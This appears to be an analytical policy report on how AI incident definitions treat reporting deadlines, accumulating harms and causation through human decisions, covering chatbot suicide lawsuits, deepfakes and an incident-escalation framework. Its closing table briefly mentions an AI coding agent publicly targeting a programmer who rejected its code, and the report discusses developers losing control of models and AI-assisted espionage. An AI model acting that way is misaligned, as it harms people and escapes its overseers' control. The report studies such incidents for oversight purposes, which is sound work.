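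The first reading is more sensible, since nobody can report a connection they have no reason to suspect. The draft guidance repeats the phrase about becoming aware without clarifying which reading applies. The code of practice avoids the ambiguity by referring to awareness of the model's involvement.

A disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is irreversible, and a provider may not be able to tell within the two days it has to report. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include damage to a power substation that would take years to repair or replace. If the provider is still unsure, the Commission's draft guidance is that it should file an initial report anyway. A similarly clear instruction for uncertain causation would help with harms that take months to trace.

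### When the link appears months later

The date of a report can depend more on which event starts the reporting period than on how many days are allowed. Suppose hackers steal a frontier model's weights on March 1, 2027, and the developer notices the theft the same day. On September 1, someone uses the stolen model to injure a person. The developer learns of the injury on December 10, along with evidence that connects it to the theft.

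| Rule | Event to report | Report due by |
|---|---|---|
| California | Theft that results in death or bodily injury | December 25 |
| New York and Illinois | Theft that results in death or bodily injury | December 13 |
| EU code of practice | The theft itself | March 6 |

New York and Illinois would hear about the theft 12 days before California. The EU's AI Office would hear about it nine months before any of them, because the code does not require an injury. Cutting California's deadline from 15 days to three would therefore bring the warning forward far less than dropping the injury requirement would.

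### What happens when a rule sets no window

None of the reporting rules in the first table sets a general latency window, so a harm can appear years later and still meet the definition. The rules also set no general accumulation window. This has the opposite effect on the count, because nobody has clear authority to add separate harms together and small ones tend to stay below the cutoff.

Suppose a company's system causes one death a week and the cutoff is more than 50 deaths. The total passes the cutoff over a year (52 deaths) but not over six months (26). If the rule gives no period, the company can treat each death as a separate event and never reach the cutoff. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's law refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. They propose grouping incidents over a window whose length depends on the type of root cause.

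The Commission's draft guidance would limit reports of fundamental-rights breaches to those that interfere significantly with people's rights "on a large scale", but it also gives no period for measuring the scale. The hypothetical hiring tool wrongly rejected 1,000 people over two years, or about 42 a month. A regulator who looks at the whole two years has a much stronger case for calling this "large" than one who looks at a single month.

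Under the EU code, if several similar serious incidents occur within the reporting timelines, a company may include them in its report on the first. Each incident must already be serious, so unlike an accumulation window, the rule doesn't combine small harms to reach the cutoff. It only reduces the number of reports. Three similar deaths in one week could produce one report, while the same three deaths spread over several months would normally produce three. Using the number of reports to measure harm would make the second case look worse.

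Even without a latency window, a late harm counts only if someone can connect it to the AI system, which gets harder as records disappear. The EU code requires companies to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but this rule may not cover the logs of a conversation or decision that nobody recognized as harmful at the time. The OECD monitor's four-day limit can also separate a late harm from its original record.

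Even the dates in official reports may not show how long a harm took to appear. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission's reporting template has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection but doesn't formally define them. The end date could be the day the provider fixed the system, the day the harm stopped, or the day someone put it right. The start date is just as uncertain in the emergency-call case. One provider might enter March 1, when the software made its mistake, and another September 1, when the caller died. The delay before detection would be more than nine months from the first date and a little over three from the second.

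### Rules that do specify a period

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms, uses duration as one measure of severity. Gomez and colleagues list its thresholds for a serious failure, which include lasting more than 24 hours, affecting more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, and having a financial impact of more than €100,000. DORA also requires firms to add together related incidents with the same root cause.

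The 24-hour threshold is a minimum duration, not a latency or accumulation window, so a failure is more likely to count the longer it lasts. AIAAIC's requirement that an event be "sudden" and OpenAI's preference for tracking harms that people feel immediately have the opposite effect.

A minimum duration suits bank outages because there is usually a record of when a payment system stopped and restarted. It would be much less useful for a biased hiring tool, because almost any bias will last more than a day. The threshold would exclude very little unless the regulator combined it with others, such as a minimum number of people affected.

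The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, added up deaths over a set period. Participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity (then about 800 million people) within five years.

The definition needs a time limit because roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes, so even with no catastrophe, the equivalent of a tenth of humanity dies about every 13 years. But the choice of five years excludes some enormous harms. If an AI-related breakdown in food production killed 1% of humanity every year for 20 years, the total would be far above 10%, but no five-year period would reach the threshold. The state laws give a number of deaths but don't specify how long "a single incident" can last. The definition's fixed limit is an advantage over them because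 two people who agree on which deaths the event caused can also agree on whether it qualifies.

### England's 28-day rule

Death counts show how much a time limit can change a total, because governments record nearly every death and its date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Public Health England, then responsible for England's daily count, included everyone who had tested positive and later died, whatever the cause and however long afterward. A person who recovered in April and died in a traffic accident in July still counted as a COVID-19 death.

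The agency chose this method to avoid missing deaths in the first weeks, when nobody could have tested positive long before dying. But as more patients recovered, the total included more unrelated deaths.

On August 12, 2020, the government adopted for England the limit Scotland was already using, 28 days after a positive test. The change cut the UK total from 46,706 deaths to 41,329 in a single day, a drop of about 12%.

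The new rule had the opposite flaw, because it excluded patients who died of COVID-19 after five or six weeks in intensive care. Public Health England therefore announced a second measure that combined a time limit with a doctor's judgment about the cause. It counted deaths within 60 days of a positive test, and later deaths if the death certificate mentioned COVID-19.

The daily count used the 28-day limit instead of a causation rule. Comparing two dates is much faster than investigating a death, and it gives a reasonable answer if most people who die of a disease die soon after testing positive. A regulator could use a similar shortcut for AI incidents, but only if it knew how soon that type of harm usually appears.

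### Hurricane Maria's missing deaths

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, and for months the official death toll was 64. The government counted deaths that officials had individually attributed to the storm. This method missed many people who died later because they had no electricity, medicine or way to reach a hospital. Researchers at George Washington University found that doctors often did not know how to record a disaster's role on a death certificate.

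The government commissioned a new estimate from the researchers, who published it in August 2018. They used death records from July 2010 to August 2017 to estimate how many people would normally have died in the months after the hurricane, adjusting for age, sex, season and the many residents who had left the island. They subtracted that number from the actual deaths. The difference, known as excess deaths, was 2,975 from September 2017 to February 2018 (95% confidence interval 2,658 to 3,290). The government adopted 2,975 as the official toll.

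It would be wrong to credit the whole increase to a longer time window, because the researchers also changed the method. Their results for shorter periods help to separate the two effects:

| Method and period | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Deaths that officials attributed individually | 64 |
| Excess deaths, September to October 2017 | 1,271 |
| Excess deaths, September to December 2017 | 2,098 |
| Excess deaths, September 2017 to February 2018 | 2,975 |

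Counting excess deaths over only two months gives a figure about 20 times the original toll. Extending the period to six months more than doubles that figure. The change of method raised the count by a larger factor than the longer period did, but a researcher who stopped at the end of October would have missed 1,704 deaths. The researchers also found that the risk of death in the poorest areas was still elevated when their study ended in February, so that was not a natural end point either.

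### Why these methods are harder to use for AI

Both cases suggest that an AI incident total means little unless the reader knows how long its compilers waited for harm to appear and how they connected the harm to the system. Two teams could review the same deaths and produce very different totals without either making a factual error. But neither England's method nor Puerto Rico's transfers easily to AI.

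England's rule counted from the date of a positive test. Daily chatbot use has no equivalent date. Daily users are always within 28 days of their last conversation, so a 28-day rule based on that conversation would count every death among them, whatever the cause. The OpenAI figures that Gomez and colleagues cite imply that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users. If two in every thousand of them died in a year, the rule would attribute about 1.4 million deaths to the chatbot, nearly all of them unrelated to it. Counting from the first conversation instead would exclude anyone who came to harm after months of use.

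A shorter window wouldn't fix this. The useful date would be the day the chatbot began to affect the person's decisions, and there may be no such day. An investigator might find one in the logs of a single case, but not quickly enough to serve the purpose of England's rule, which was to replace an investigation.

For a baseline, the Puerto Rico researchers had years of death records from before the hurricane, which reached the whole island within about a day. A baseline is harder to set for AI because people adopted it gradually, while their work, schools and other technology were also changing. Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups may differ in age, income or health, and AI can also affect non-users. A person who has never opened a chatbot can miss out on a job because of a screening tool or believe a fabricated video.

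The comparison works better when an AI system has a clear starting date. If an employer turned on a hiring tool in January 2024, a researcher could compare the share of older applicants hired before and after, then look for the same change over that period at employers that didn't adopt the tool. A major chatbot update also has a date, and if the company releases it to some users first, the remaining users serve as a temporary comparison group. These methods require data that usually only the employer or developer has. They also work poorly for harms that take longer to appear than the time between releases.

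Estimates of excess deaths also pose a problem for reporting laws because they don't identify the people who died because of the event. The researchers estimated that Puerto Rico had 2,975 more deaths than expected, but they couldn't identify which deaths made up the excess. A developer that found a similar excess among its users would struggle to fit the result into a report to California, which must include the date and a short description of a particular incident.

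## Causation rules and harms that pass through human decisions

Anyone applying an AI incident definition normally starts with one harmed person and asks whether an AI system caused the harm, which is the reverse of how an excess-death estimate works. The answer is least clear when a human decision comes between the system and the harm, as when a doctor trusts a wrong reading of a scan, traders sell because of a fake photograph, or a teenager acts on what a chatbot told him. These human-mediated harms matter a great deal for AI because most widely used systems produce text, images, scores or recommendations, which hurt people mainly when someone acts on them.

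### What each wording requires

In AIID, a system is "implicated" if it played an important role in the chain of events. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that the system need not be the only or main cause. The but-for test covers what the system did, what it failed to do, and what its operators authorized it to do, so a failed detection can count as well as a harmful recommendation. A system can also be implicated without malfunctioning, as when a fraudster uses a voice-cloning tool that works perfectly.

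The OECD also covers harm from a system that works as designed, since its definition refers to the "development, use or malfunction" of one or more AI systems. The EU's definition also includes harm that results "directly or indirectly", but the harm must result from "an incident or malfunctioning". In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended and an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. A deepfake generator that produces a convincing deepfake has worked as intended, so it fits neither description. The two definitions can therefore give different results for most deliberate misuse, despite their similar wording. A regulator would have some room to argue otherwise, because the draft also lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example and warns against drawing a strict line between the two terms.

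Under California's SB 53, a theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it "results in" death or injury, and a loss of control only if it is "causing" death or injury. The category for catastrophes covers harm "resulting from" a catastrophic risk. Lawyers would normally read all three phrases as requiring at least but-for causation. The definition of catastrophic risk is looser and requires only that the developer's activities "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage. The statute therefore sets a fairly low bar for how much a model must contribute to a disaster, but strictly limits which kinds of disaster count.

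SB 53's exclusion for public information is also a causation rule. If a weapon-maker could have found substantially the same instructions outside an AI model, the model's help doesn't count. This is a but-for test, except that it depends on whether the information was available elsewhere, not on what this weapon-maker would have done without the model. The exclusion therefore applies even to someone who would never have found the instructions without the model's help.

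| Text | What must lead to the harm | Required link | Can a person's decision be part of the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | A system's action, output, omission or delegated authority | Important role; but-for test | Yes |
| OECD | Development, use or malfunction of one or more systems | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | Yes |
| EU AI Act | An incident or malfunctioning | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | Yes, but the draft guidance excludes users' unexpected errors |
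| SB 53 | Stolen weights, loss of control, or one of the listed dangers | "Results in", "causing", "resulting from"; "materially contribute" for catastrophic risk | Yes for weapons; not for cyberattacks and listed crimes if a person meaningfully oversees the model |

### What the harm is compared with

A but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and AIID and the Commission use different comparisons. AIID's editors imagine the event without the AI system. The Commission's draft guidance treats an incident or malfunction as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, so the comparison is with the same system working properly.

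Suppose a hospital's doctors miss one tumor in ten when they work alone. The hospital adopts a tool that misses one in twenty, and the doctors follow it. Under the Commission's comparison, the tool's error is a cause whenever it misses a tumor, because a correct reading would have led to treatment. AIID's comparison counts the tool as a cause only if an unaided doctor would probably have seen that tumor. Doctors would have caught some of the tumors that the tool misses, so the hospital would have its first AI incidents under either comparison, even though it would miss half as many tumors as before.

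A harm can be real even if the system prevents more harm than it causes, so this isn't a flaw in either test. But it means a hospital can't decide from an incident record whether to keep the tool.

Both tests are hard to apply when a second cause would have produced the same result. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, and that person would otherwise have received the same advice from a rival chatbot, removing either chatbot alone would not change the result. Read literally, AIID's test would count neither as a cause. The OECD's phrase "one or more AI systems" helps because it lets a compiler consider the two chatbots together. Atherton and McGregor call the but-for question "usually sufficient", so an editor can set it aside in such a case.

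### The Commission's examples of indirect harm

The draft guidance gives four examples of indirect causation, and in each of them a person or organization acts on what the system produced:

- A system analyzes a medical image incorrectly, and a physician makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient.
- A system classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor fails to detect a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.
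- A credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable, and a lender refuses a loan.
- A recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the candidates who pass.

So the Commission doesn't think that a human decision breaks the causal chain. In the recruitment example, the human decision is minimal, because a recruiter chooses among the applications that remain and nobody decides to reject the people who were harmed.

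Most of these examples would still not be reportable under Article 73. When an AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, the Act requires its maker to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries are reported under the separate system for medical devices. Software that reads scans or sorts patients by risk is usually a medical device in the EU, so Article 73 would mostly not cover the injuries in the two clearest examples. A single refused loan would probably not be reportable either, because the draft counts only large-scale breaches of rights. Only the recruitment example is clearly both indirect and reportable.

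The draft also limits causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". How much this excludes depends on which errors count as expected. The AI Act requires providers to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A doctor who believes a confident but wrong reading is therefore making an error that the Act anticipates. Loading the wrong patient's scan is harder to classify. The provider makes the first judgment because it has to file the report, and it has an obvious interest in classifying its customers' errors as unexpected.

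The Commission published the draft in September 2025. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed it as a draft on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* after the EU amended the Act in July 2026. Sources disagree on whether the delay covers Article 73 itself. Latvijas Banka applies the later dates to the reporting duty, but Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus* reports that Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, to AI in one group of regulated products, which includes machinery, lifts and toys. A company that makes AI for lifts would be wise to assume the earlier date.

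### How SB 53 excludes people

Under SB 53, human involvement can exclude only some kinds of harm. Expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction counts even though it normally goes to a person, who then decides whether to build and use the weapon. Cyberattacks and the listed crimes, such as theft, count only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

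A $2 billion theft fits the definition if a frontier model finds the victims, writes the messages and moves the money without anyone directing it. It no longer fits if a criminal reads the model's plans and approves each transfer, even though the victims lose the same amount and the model does most of the same work.

Real attacks can combine autonomous AI work with human decisions. Gomez and colleagues include a case in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that the AI had done most of the work and that people had stepped in at only a handful of decision points in each campaign. If an attack like this destroyed $2 billion of property, the developer could argue that those decisions were human "intervention", and the state could reply that a few approvals are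 not "meaningful". Under Gomez and colleagues' escalation framework, the case goes straight to the highest level of response without settling this question.

The exclusion is reasonable in one respect, because criminal law already covers people who hack and steal, and legislators wanted a law about new dangers. But that reasoning is about who should be punished, while SB 53's incident category determines what must be reported to the state. A sharp rise in the damage one criminal can do with a model's help seems like something a state would want to know about. The July 2025 draft of the bill, which covered help with a cyberattack, would have been more useful for detecting such a rise. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their laws have the same gap.

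SB 53 fits persuasion even less well. If a model talked 60 people into killing themselves, the deaths would meet the casualty threshold, provided they could be counted as a single incident. But California treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime from murder, and that crime isn't on SB 53's list.

### Why a case-by-case test can count nobody

Investigators often have to decide in each case whether the AI system "more likely than not" made the difference. Counting cases this way can give a total that is far from the true number.

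Suppose a study follows a chatbot's users and a similar group of non-users for a year. The users suffer a certain harm 1.5 times as often, so the relative risk, RR, is 1.5. There are 300 cases among the users. Without the chatbot, the same people would have had 300 ÷ 1.5 = 200 cases, which leaves 100 excess cases. The excess share of cases among exposed people is:

(RR − 1) / RR = (1.5 − 1) / 1.5 = 1/3

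The study doesn't show which 100 cases are the excess ones. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, each of the 300 has a one-third chance of being an excess case. An investigator who counts a case only if the chatbot more likely than not made the difference will therefore count none of them.

The test switches from counting nobody to counting everybody when the relative risk passes 2. American courts have faced this problem in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* in 1995, a federal appeals court asked for statistical evidence that a drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. The table shows how many of the 300 cases count at different relative risks, both under this test and under a laxer one that requires only a one-in-four chance of causation.

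| Relative risk | Excess cases among 300 | Chance for each case | Counted under "more likely than not" | Counted if a one-in-four chance is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 50 | 17% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 33% | 0 | 300 |
| 2 | 150 | 50% | 0 | 300 |
| 3 | 200 | 67% | 300 | 300 |

A strict causation standard undercounts incidents and a looser one overcounts them, because cases that look alike must all be counted or all be excluded. Adding up the probability that AI caused the harm in each case does give the right total, since 300 cases with a one-third chance each add up to 100. But it doesn't identify which cases belong on a list of incidents.

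The laxer column matters because Article 73 requires only a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, which could be well below 50%. The draft guidance blurs this threshold because its definition of causation uses "reasonably likely" and "more probable" interchangeably to describe the chance that the harm would not have occurred otherwise. With a relative risk of 1.5, a provider could have to file 300 reports under the first reading but would have to file none under the second.

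The formula gives the correct excess only if the relative risk measures the chatbot's effect. If lonely people use chatbots more and would come to harm more often even without them, part of the 1.5 relative risk is due to loneliness, and the true excess is below 100.

But even if the relative risk is exactly right, the formula can understate how many people the chatbot harmed. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland argued in 1999 that it is a mistake to treat the excess share as the probability of causation, and doing so can go wrong here in two ways.

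The formula can understate how often a chatbot caused the harm if the chatbot helps some people and harms others. Suppose 200 people would have suffered the harm without the chatbot, and it prevents the harm for 60 of them but causes it for 160 other people. The total is then 200 − 60 + 160 = 300 cases, of which the chatbot caused 160, or 53%. Each case would therefore meet a "more likely than not" test, but the excess is still only 100, so the formula gives one-third.

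The formula also misses changes in timing. If the chatbot brings a death forward from November to March, the annual total doesn't change, so the formula doesn't count it. The excess-death estimate for Hurricane Maria would likewise miss deaths that the storm brought forward within the study period. The Commission's phrase "in its concrete form" handles this well, because a death in March is not the same concrete harm as a death in November. If the relative risk is right, 100 is therefore the smallest number of cases in which the chatbot made a difference, and the real number could be much higher.

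All of this applies when investigators have only statistics. Records of what happened to a particular person can raise or lower the one-third figure considerably, and those records are the main evidence in the lawsuits over chatbots.

### Self-harm after long chatbot use

The best-known of these lawsuits is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine filed it in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. Their complaint draws on months of his conversations with ChatGPT, which he first used for schoolwork. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death.

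OpenAI answered in November 2025, denying that it caused the death. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. It attributed any harm at least partly to his misuse of the product. At the end of 2025, no court had ruled on whether ChatGPT caused his death.

OpenAI's points concern different parts of a causation test. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to whether he would have died without the chatbot, and they suggest that he might have. But something that hastens a vulnerable person's death, or makes it more likely, can still be a cause. Misuse is relevant to what a developer should be responsible for. Under a standard like the Commission's, the question would be whether the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and it seems very foreseeable that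 a distressed teenager would get around a chatbot's safeguards.

The result of a but-for test also depends on which part of the conversation is hypothetically removed. Gomez and colleagues find that the test becomes unanswerable for a single interaction, because no one message can be shown to have made the difference. It is easier to apply to the whole exchange, since someone might reasonably conclude that months of conversation changed what a person did without being able to identify the message responsible. AIID's guide allows for this by listing "repeated harmful interaction" among the things that can turn a chatbot's bad response into an incident.

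More lawsuits have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs.

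A definition that required a court finding of causation would exclude many of these cases for years, and some permanently. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over harm to young users of Character.AI's chatbots, so those cases won't produce a verdict on causation. AIID can include such cases because it records allegations. When a case settles without an admission, its editors continue to describe the wrongdoing as alleged.

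### A clinician or a patient acts on a wrong output

When a doctor relies on a wrong AI output and a patient is hurt, AIID and the OECD count the harm. The EU recognizes the causal link but usually leaves the injury to medical-device reporting.

That arrangement works only if the software is a medical device. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. The patient was the only person who could check the schedule. If a hospital's approved dosing software had produced it, a doctor would probably have checked it, and the manufacturer would have had a reporting system to use.

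The patient's decision was therefore a much weaker safeguard than the one in the hospital case, yet a rule that stops tracing causation at human choices would treat the two cases alike. It might even treat the patient's case as further from the AI, because she chose to follow advice about her own body. That would be a mistake, because people's decisions depend more on an output when they are less able to judge it.

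### A public or market reaction to a fake

On May 22, 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on social media. US share prices dipped for a few minutes and recovered after officials said no explosion had occurred. The harm was small, and it passed through the person who posted the image, the accounts that repeated it, and the traders or trading programs that sold.

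AIID's guide covers this kind of chain if someone circulated the fake and it had a documented harmful effect. A price dip that lasts minutes is close to the lower limit of what counts as harmful, although anyone who sold at the bottom lost money. An event can also stay in the database when a human decision prevents the harm. If a voice-cloning scam persuades someone to transfer money but a bank employee stops the transfer, the event is a near miss.

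The OECD's wording could include the sell-off as indirect harm to property. Under the EU's definition, the fake image may not count as a malfunction, and the fall in share prices seems unlikely to count as property damage. The draft guidance describes property damage as serious when it leaves the property unfit for its intended use, and sets a minimum of 5% of the purchase price. SB 53 excludes losses in the value of shares, so a fake that erased hundreds of billions of dollars from the stock market would not reach its $1 billion threshold.

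That exclusion is defensible, since share prices move for many reasons and often recover. But a false report can also start a bank run or a stampede, where the losses are lasting and extend beyond investors.

### A failure to warn

AIID counts a school shooting as Incident 1375. According to Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI's internal systems had flagged violent conversations with the user who later carried out the shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. Gomez and colleagues discarded the case when they tested their own framework, because AI was "a potential detection channel, not in the causal chain".

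The disagreement arises partly because each defines the AI system differently. If the system is only the software, it worked as intended when it flagged the conversations, and without it there would have been no flag for anyone to ignore. But for Atherton and McGregor, an AI system can include the people who operate it and the procedures of the organization that runs it. On that view, the system includes the staff who review flagged conversations, so the failure to call the police is an omission by the system.

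The broader view still requires evidence that calling the police would have made a difference, which depends on what they would have learned and done. It also makes the record more about OpenAI's procedures than about its model, which may well be more useful because a company can change its procedures.

Gomez and colleagues' framework is instead meant for deciding whether an event needs an international response, so discarding the case there doesn't mean that nobody should record it. But their causation test comes first, and an event that fails it gets no further assessment. They also discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which AI's involvement was unconfirmed and the accused already knew some toxicology. The test has confidence levels for the causal link, but an unconfirmed AI role can still end the assessment, even when the weapon could kill many people.

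The table shows how the four chains would probably fare. The results in the last column depend on severity as well as causation, because a single death would usually fall below SB 53's severity cutoff.

| Chain | AIID | OECD | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's self-harm after long chatbot use | Yes, as an allegation | Yes, if the link is accepted | Perhaps, through the duties on general-purpose models | No |
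| A clinician acts on a wrong output and a patient is hurt | Yes | Yes | Causal link accepted, but medical-device law usually handles the report | No |
| A fake causes a panic or sell-off | Yes, with documented harm | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| A company doesn't pass on a flagged threat | Yes | Unclear | Doubtful | No |

### The case for stopping at a human choice

An old legal argument supports leaving out harms that pass through someone else's decision. *Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, explains the principle that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first of responsibility for what follows. If someone leaves a ladder outside and a burglar uses it to break into a house, the burglar caused the break-in. On this view, blaming an AI developer for a fraud understates the fraudster's responsibility. Blaming developers could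 also make professionals careless, because a doctor who can blame the software has less reason to check it.

But the principle covers fewer AI harms than it first seems to, because it applies only to choices that are free and informed. The fraudster acts freely and knows the facts. The doctor who trusts a false reading isn't informed, and a 16-year-old in a suicidal crisis is not clearly acting freely. A rule that excluded every harm involving a human choice would go further than the legal tradition it relies on.

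A second reason to stop tracing causes is foreseeability. Developers can prepare only for uses they can anticipate, and it seems unfair to hold them responsible for every strange thing people do with their products. This is a good reason to limit liability but a poor reason to limit a record. A database restricted to foreseeable harms would leave out the first case of every new kind, and people learn what is foreseeable partly from records of what has already happened.

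The practical problem of evidence is harder to answer. Without some causal filter, a record would include many people who had used a chatbot for unrelated reasons, as it would under a 28-day rule. But the evidence needed to apply a filter is split up. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers can usually see the conversation but not the harm, while the people who could assess the harm can't see the conversation. Doctors treating an overdose don't know what a chatbot told the patient, and the developer doesn't know that the patient is in the hospital. Transcripts help, but they show what a chatbot wrote more clearly than how much it influenced what the person did.

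### Recording harm without assigning blame

The usual reply is that recording a harm need not assign blame for it. Atherton and McGregor warn that "implicated" doesn't mean that a developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect, and that responsibility may be shared among developers, operators, institutions and users. Aviation investigators follow a similar no-blame principle. The Commission takes this position too. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal on the reporting template for general-purpose models, notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

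An incident can be counted even when a human may be responsible for the harm. Its entry can state both that a doctor made the final decision and that the software's output was wrong, and leave a court to divide the blame.

The form's sentence about admissions is less convincing as a promise to companies. Under the draft guidance, a national authority that receives a report on a high-risk system has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include action against the product. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. The paper suggests separate systems, such as a voluntary channel for learning and another through which citizens' reports could lead to audits.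 States and families are suing OpenAI, so the sentence on the form probably won't make its lawyers more candid.

A voluntary reporting channel with legal protection would suit cases where causation is uncertain, such as self-harm by a user with a long history of distress. A company could describe what its chatbot wrote without having to say why the person acted.

### SB 243 and counting without a causation test

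California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, avoids the causation problem by counting something else. It covers "companion chatbots", systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes some bots, such as those that businesses use only for customer service. Operators must have a procedure to prevent their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service.

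From July 2027, operators will also have to give the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report on the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. A referral counts without proof that the chatbot caused the user's distress or that the user came to harm. The referral happens before any human decision that could break the chain of causation, so nobody has to determine whether one did.

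SB 243 does require causation when someone sues. A person who suffers an injury "as a result of" a violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law therefore applies a stricter test to claims for damages than to the information the state gathers, and SB 53 would benefit from the same division.

The referral count could easily mislead as a measure of harm. It will rise if more users are in distress, but also if the chatbot gets more users or becomes better at recognizing distress. The law doesn't require operators to report how many users they have, so the state can't calculate the number of referrals per user. One person can also generate many referrals, and a death doesn't add to the count. OpenAI says it directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times before he died. If ChatGPT falls under the law, and if each of those had been a referral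 of the kind the law describes, they would have added more than 100 to the total.

The count also leaves out every conversation in which the chatbot did not detect a problem, so an operator whose safeguards never worked could truthfully report zero.

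## Slow and accumulating harms

Under the state frontier AI laws, 60 deaths can count as a catastrophe or not be reportable at all, depending on whether they result from a single incident. Suppose a frontier model gives a terrorist expert-level help with a chemical weapon, and the attack kills 60 people. The developer has to report it because a single incident caused more than 50 deaths. Now suppose the same model gives dangerous medical advice to 60 users in separate conversations over a year, and all of them die. The developer doesn't have to report these deaths because no conversation led to more than one.

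Bad medical advice also isn't among the dangers these laws list. Suppose instead that the model helps each of 60 poisoners, who have never met, make a chemical weapon, and each kills one person. The laws do list that danger, so only the phrase "a single incident" keeps the deaths below the cutoff. A state lawyer could argue that the model's faulty safeguard was the single incident. But that argument is harder to win because California's legislature dropped the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from an earlier draft.

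In the EU, a single death counts as a serious incident, so nobody has to add the 60 deaths together. If the model falls under the rules on systemic risk, its provider could have to file up to 60 reports. But if the advice made 60,000 people mildly ill, no case would count as serious harm to health, and the AI Act has no rule for combining them.

The databases already hold similar cases. The AI Incident Database's page *ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation* collects related records. It lists individual deaths as separate incidents, along with another incident about mental health crises among ChatGPT users in general. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) puts dozens of cases into one record. A separate OECD record, *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025), covers an overlapping subject.

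| Definition | 60 deaths in one attack | 60 deaths after 60 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | One incident | Anything from one incident with variants to 60 incidents, if the deaths become public |
| OECD monitor | One incident, or more if coverage continues | One or more, depending on the news coverage |
| EU serious incident | Probably one | Up to 60, if someone establishes a link to the model |
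| California, New York and Illinois | One critical safety incident | None |

### A framework tested on ten cases

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether rules for escalating AI incidents would catch the events they are meant to catch. They built a framework of their own, for deciding which incidents need an international response, and walked ten real incidents through it. Gomez and colleagues arrange its eight criteria as a flowchart:

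1. Causation: did AI help cause the event, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Scope: does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone take its weights, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, the assessor judges the whole group.
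5. Harm: what kind of harm occurred, and did it reach Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Spread: does containing the incident require countries to work together?
7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly avoided incident expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

An incident escalates if it meets the third criterion, or if it is severe and crosses borders. Less severe events that reveal a wider risk lead to an "alert", and the assessor discards the rest.

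| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's chatbot Grok create sexualized images of real people | Escalate |
| Researchers get into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI coding agent publicly targets a programmer who rejected its code | Alert |
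| Indian authorities stop an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to pass on warning signs before a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-assisted influence campaigns | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network seeds AI training data with disinformation | Escalate |

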